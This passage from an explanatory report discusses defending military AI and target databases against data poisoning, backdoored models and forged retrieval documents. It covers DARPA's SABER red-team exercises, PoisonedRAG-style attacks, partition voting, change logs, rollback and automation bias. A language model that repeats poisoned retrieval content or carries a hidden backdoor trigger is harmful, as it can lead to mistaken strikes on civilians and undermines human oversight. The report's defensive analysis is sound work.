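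If a provenance ledger shows which data is suspect, throwing away a small vision model and training a new one without that data is probably safer. Retraining a large commercial model would cost far more, so a military customer would more likely switch to another version or another company.

### Attacking real vehicles to test them

Most of these tests were done in laboratories on static models. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called SABER to attack AI on vehicles that the military might field within one to three years. DARPA acknowledges on its *SABER* page that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown", because nobody has shown the attacks working in practical military settings.

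DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme of repeated exercises in which a red team, a group that plays the enemy, attacks ground and air systems. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists targets including an off-road vehicle with cameras and laser sensors and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The team has to consider several sensors at once, which should be more realistic than fooling one camera. It gets more information about the system in some tests than in others, so the exercises could show how much a stolen archive or set of model weights would help an enemy.

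BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract to help defend military AI from data poisoning, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). No results seem to be public. A red team can show that an attack works in dust and bad light, but if it found no backdoor, that would be weak evidence that none exists, because only the adversary would know the trigger.

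### Safeguards for target entries

Once a system is in use, most defences are procedures. They apply equally to forged reports, stolen passwords and honest neglect, and they mainly take staff time. No public experiments seem to have tested how well they work for target databases. The best evidence for these procedures comes from mistaken strikes and security failures in which the procedures were absent or ignored.

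A change log records who altered an entry, when, and on what evidence. The early version of the Army's NGC2 system didn't log what users did. With two-person approval, one officer proposes a change and another has to accept it from a separate account, so a single bribed officer or stolen password isn't enough to alter an entry. The rule fails if the second officer approves everything or looks only at the evidence the first one supplied.

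Suppose 1,000 false entries reach the staff and each check misses 5 percent of them. One check leaves 50. If a second check uses independent evidence, the share that gets past both is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25 percent, which is two or three entries. If both checkers consult the same faulty database, the second adds nothing, and all 50 remain.

In practice, the two checkers probably share some sources. If they share a source for one entry in five, about 12 false entries get past both checks, and ten of them come from that fifth. Making sure the sources differ would therefore help more than making either check more careful. The approval form could require each officer to name a source and its date, and the software could reject the entry if the sources were the same. The software wouldn't recognise two reports that both copied one social media post, so somebody would still have to trace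 their origin.

Expiry dates guard against outdated entries. After a set period, the software removes a target from the list of places that forces may strike until someone confirms its current use with new evidence. A warning isn't enough, since CNN's sources say senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases behind the Minab strike. If 10,000 entries expired yearly, staff would have to recheck about 40 every working day. This is a lot of work, but they could start with the places nearest to civilians.

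No-strike entries, by contrast, should not expire automatically, because a hospital could lose its protection when an analyst was too busy to renew its entry. It makes more sense to let one officer add a protected site immediately and require two to remove it, since a missing entry can lead to patients being killed, which is worse than the delay to an attack that a false entry usually causes. An enemy could exploit this rule by getting a command post listed as a clinic, so officers should still review additions later.

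Reports in a retrieval store need similar checks, since a language model may repeat whatever they contain. A unit could hold new uploads in a separate area until a second person approves them. Ghitu and Wicker also describe a 2024 defence by Xiang and colleagues that works rather like partition voting. The language model answers from each retrieved document separately, and the software then combines the answers. Four genuine documents should outweigh one forgery, but the method doesn't help if all five are forged, as they often were in the PoisonedRAG tests.

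### Rollback and fallback

Rollback means returning to a version of the data or model saved before the attack. Storing old versions is cheap, but staff need to know when the attack began to choose a clean one. The Air Force noticed in the autumn of 2026 that intruders had got into its Cloud One early that year, so a system that kept backups for only three months might have had no clean copy. Rollback also deletes genuine updates, but with a good change log, staff can restore the old copy and then repeat every change except those from the suspect account.

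An older version of a model may have the same backdoor as the current one if the vendor trained both on the same poisoned images. The safest backup is a model from a different supplier, although a second contract costs money and the two suppliers may have collected the same web pages.

A fallback procedure lets the staff continue without the suspect system, but it is hard to keep enough people who know how to do the work that way. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell of more than 2,000. An army that cut its targeting staff to 20 could not return to the old method if someone poisoned the software. It would have to strike far fewer targets. Commanders should plan for that before a war, because otherwise they will be tempted to keep using software they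 no longer trust.

### Human review and over-trust

Most of these procedures end with a person judging the evidence. People do this badly when software has already given them an answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

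That was a small laboratory study of X-rays, and a target analyst has other kinds of evidence. But the radiologists could examine the scan themselves and were not working during a battle. Media investigations on Gaza cited by the Brennan Center suggest that war makes the problem worse.

People sometimes catch errors in the records, as they did before the Belgrade and Minab strikes, but nobody with the power to stop either strike acted on what they found. Reviewers therefore need the power to suspend an entry, and someone other than the officer who wants the strike should decide whether to restore it.

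It would probably also help if the reviewer looked at the images and reports first and wrote down what the building is before seeing the software's answer. This would take longer, but may still be feasible. At the Iran war's pace of about 340 targets a day, spending half an hour on each would take 170 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Difficult targets would take much longer.

An army could measure how often its reviewers miss false entries by mixing known ones into a practice queue that can't trigger a real strike. Without such a test, a commander has no better figure than the invented 5 percent miss rate in the example above.

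### Separating military AI from commercial models

A more radical defence is to insulate military AI and personal data from commercial foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker conclude in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that this may be necessary. They argue that commercial models give attackers new ways into military systems, and worry that personal data in the models could help adversaries find and track people.

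The Pentagon already partly separates some systems by running copies of commercial models on classified networks. This protects the prompts, but any effects of poisoned training data remain because the copy has the same weights as the original. Full separation would mean training a model from scratch on data the military had vetted.

The case for this is that the alternative can't be checked. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of web documents to find 250 bad ones, scanners are unreliable on large models, and a partition vote doesn't cover a shared pretrained model. Voluntary certificates can't make up for these limits, and the standard contract clauses don't yet include the binding rules that section 1513 calls for.

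The objection to a separate military language model is that it would be expensive and probably worse than a commercial one. The military would have to replace much of the capital and talent that industry now supplies. Its supply of vetted text is also far smaller than the web. A model trained on so little text might misread reports or miss connections that a commercial model would find, and those errors can also kill people. Weaker software is fairly certain to cause harm, whereas nobody has confirmed a case of a poisoned military model.

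Separation would also not protect against insiders or decoys. A recruited engineer could poison a government-owned model as easily as a commercial one. And a purely military model would have fewer users, so fewer people would happen to notice strange behaviour.

Unlike a chatbot, a vision model that recognises vehicles doesn't need to be trained on text from the web, and its training set can be small enough to check by hand. At two minutes per image, one person could check 10,000 images in about 333 hours, or two months of full-time work. An army could reasonably build these models separately, with signed data, duplicate labels and partition voting, while using commercial chatbots for contracts and leave requests.

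The hardest cases are systems like Maven, which combine commercial language models with target data. A full replacement would be expensive, but the military could bar the language model from creating or changing target entries. An analyst could still use it to search reports, then open the original documents and enter the target under their own name.
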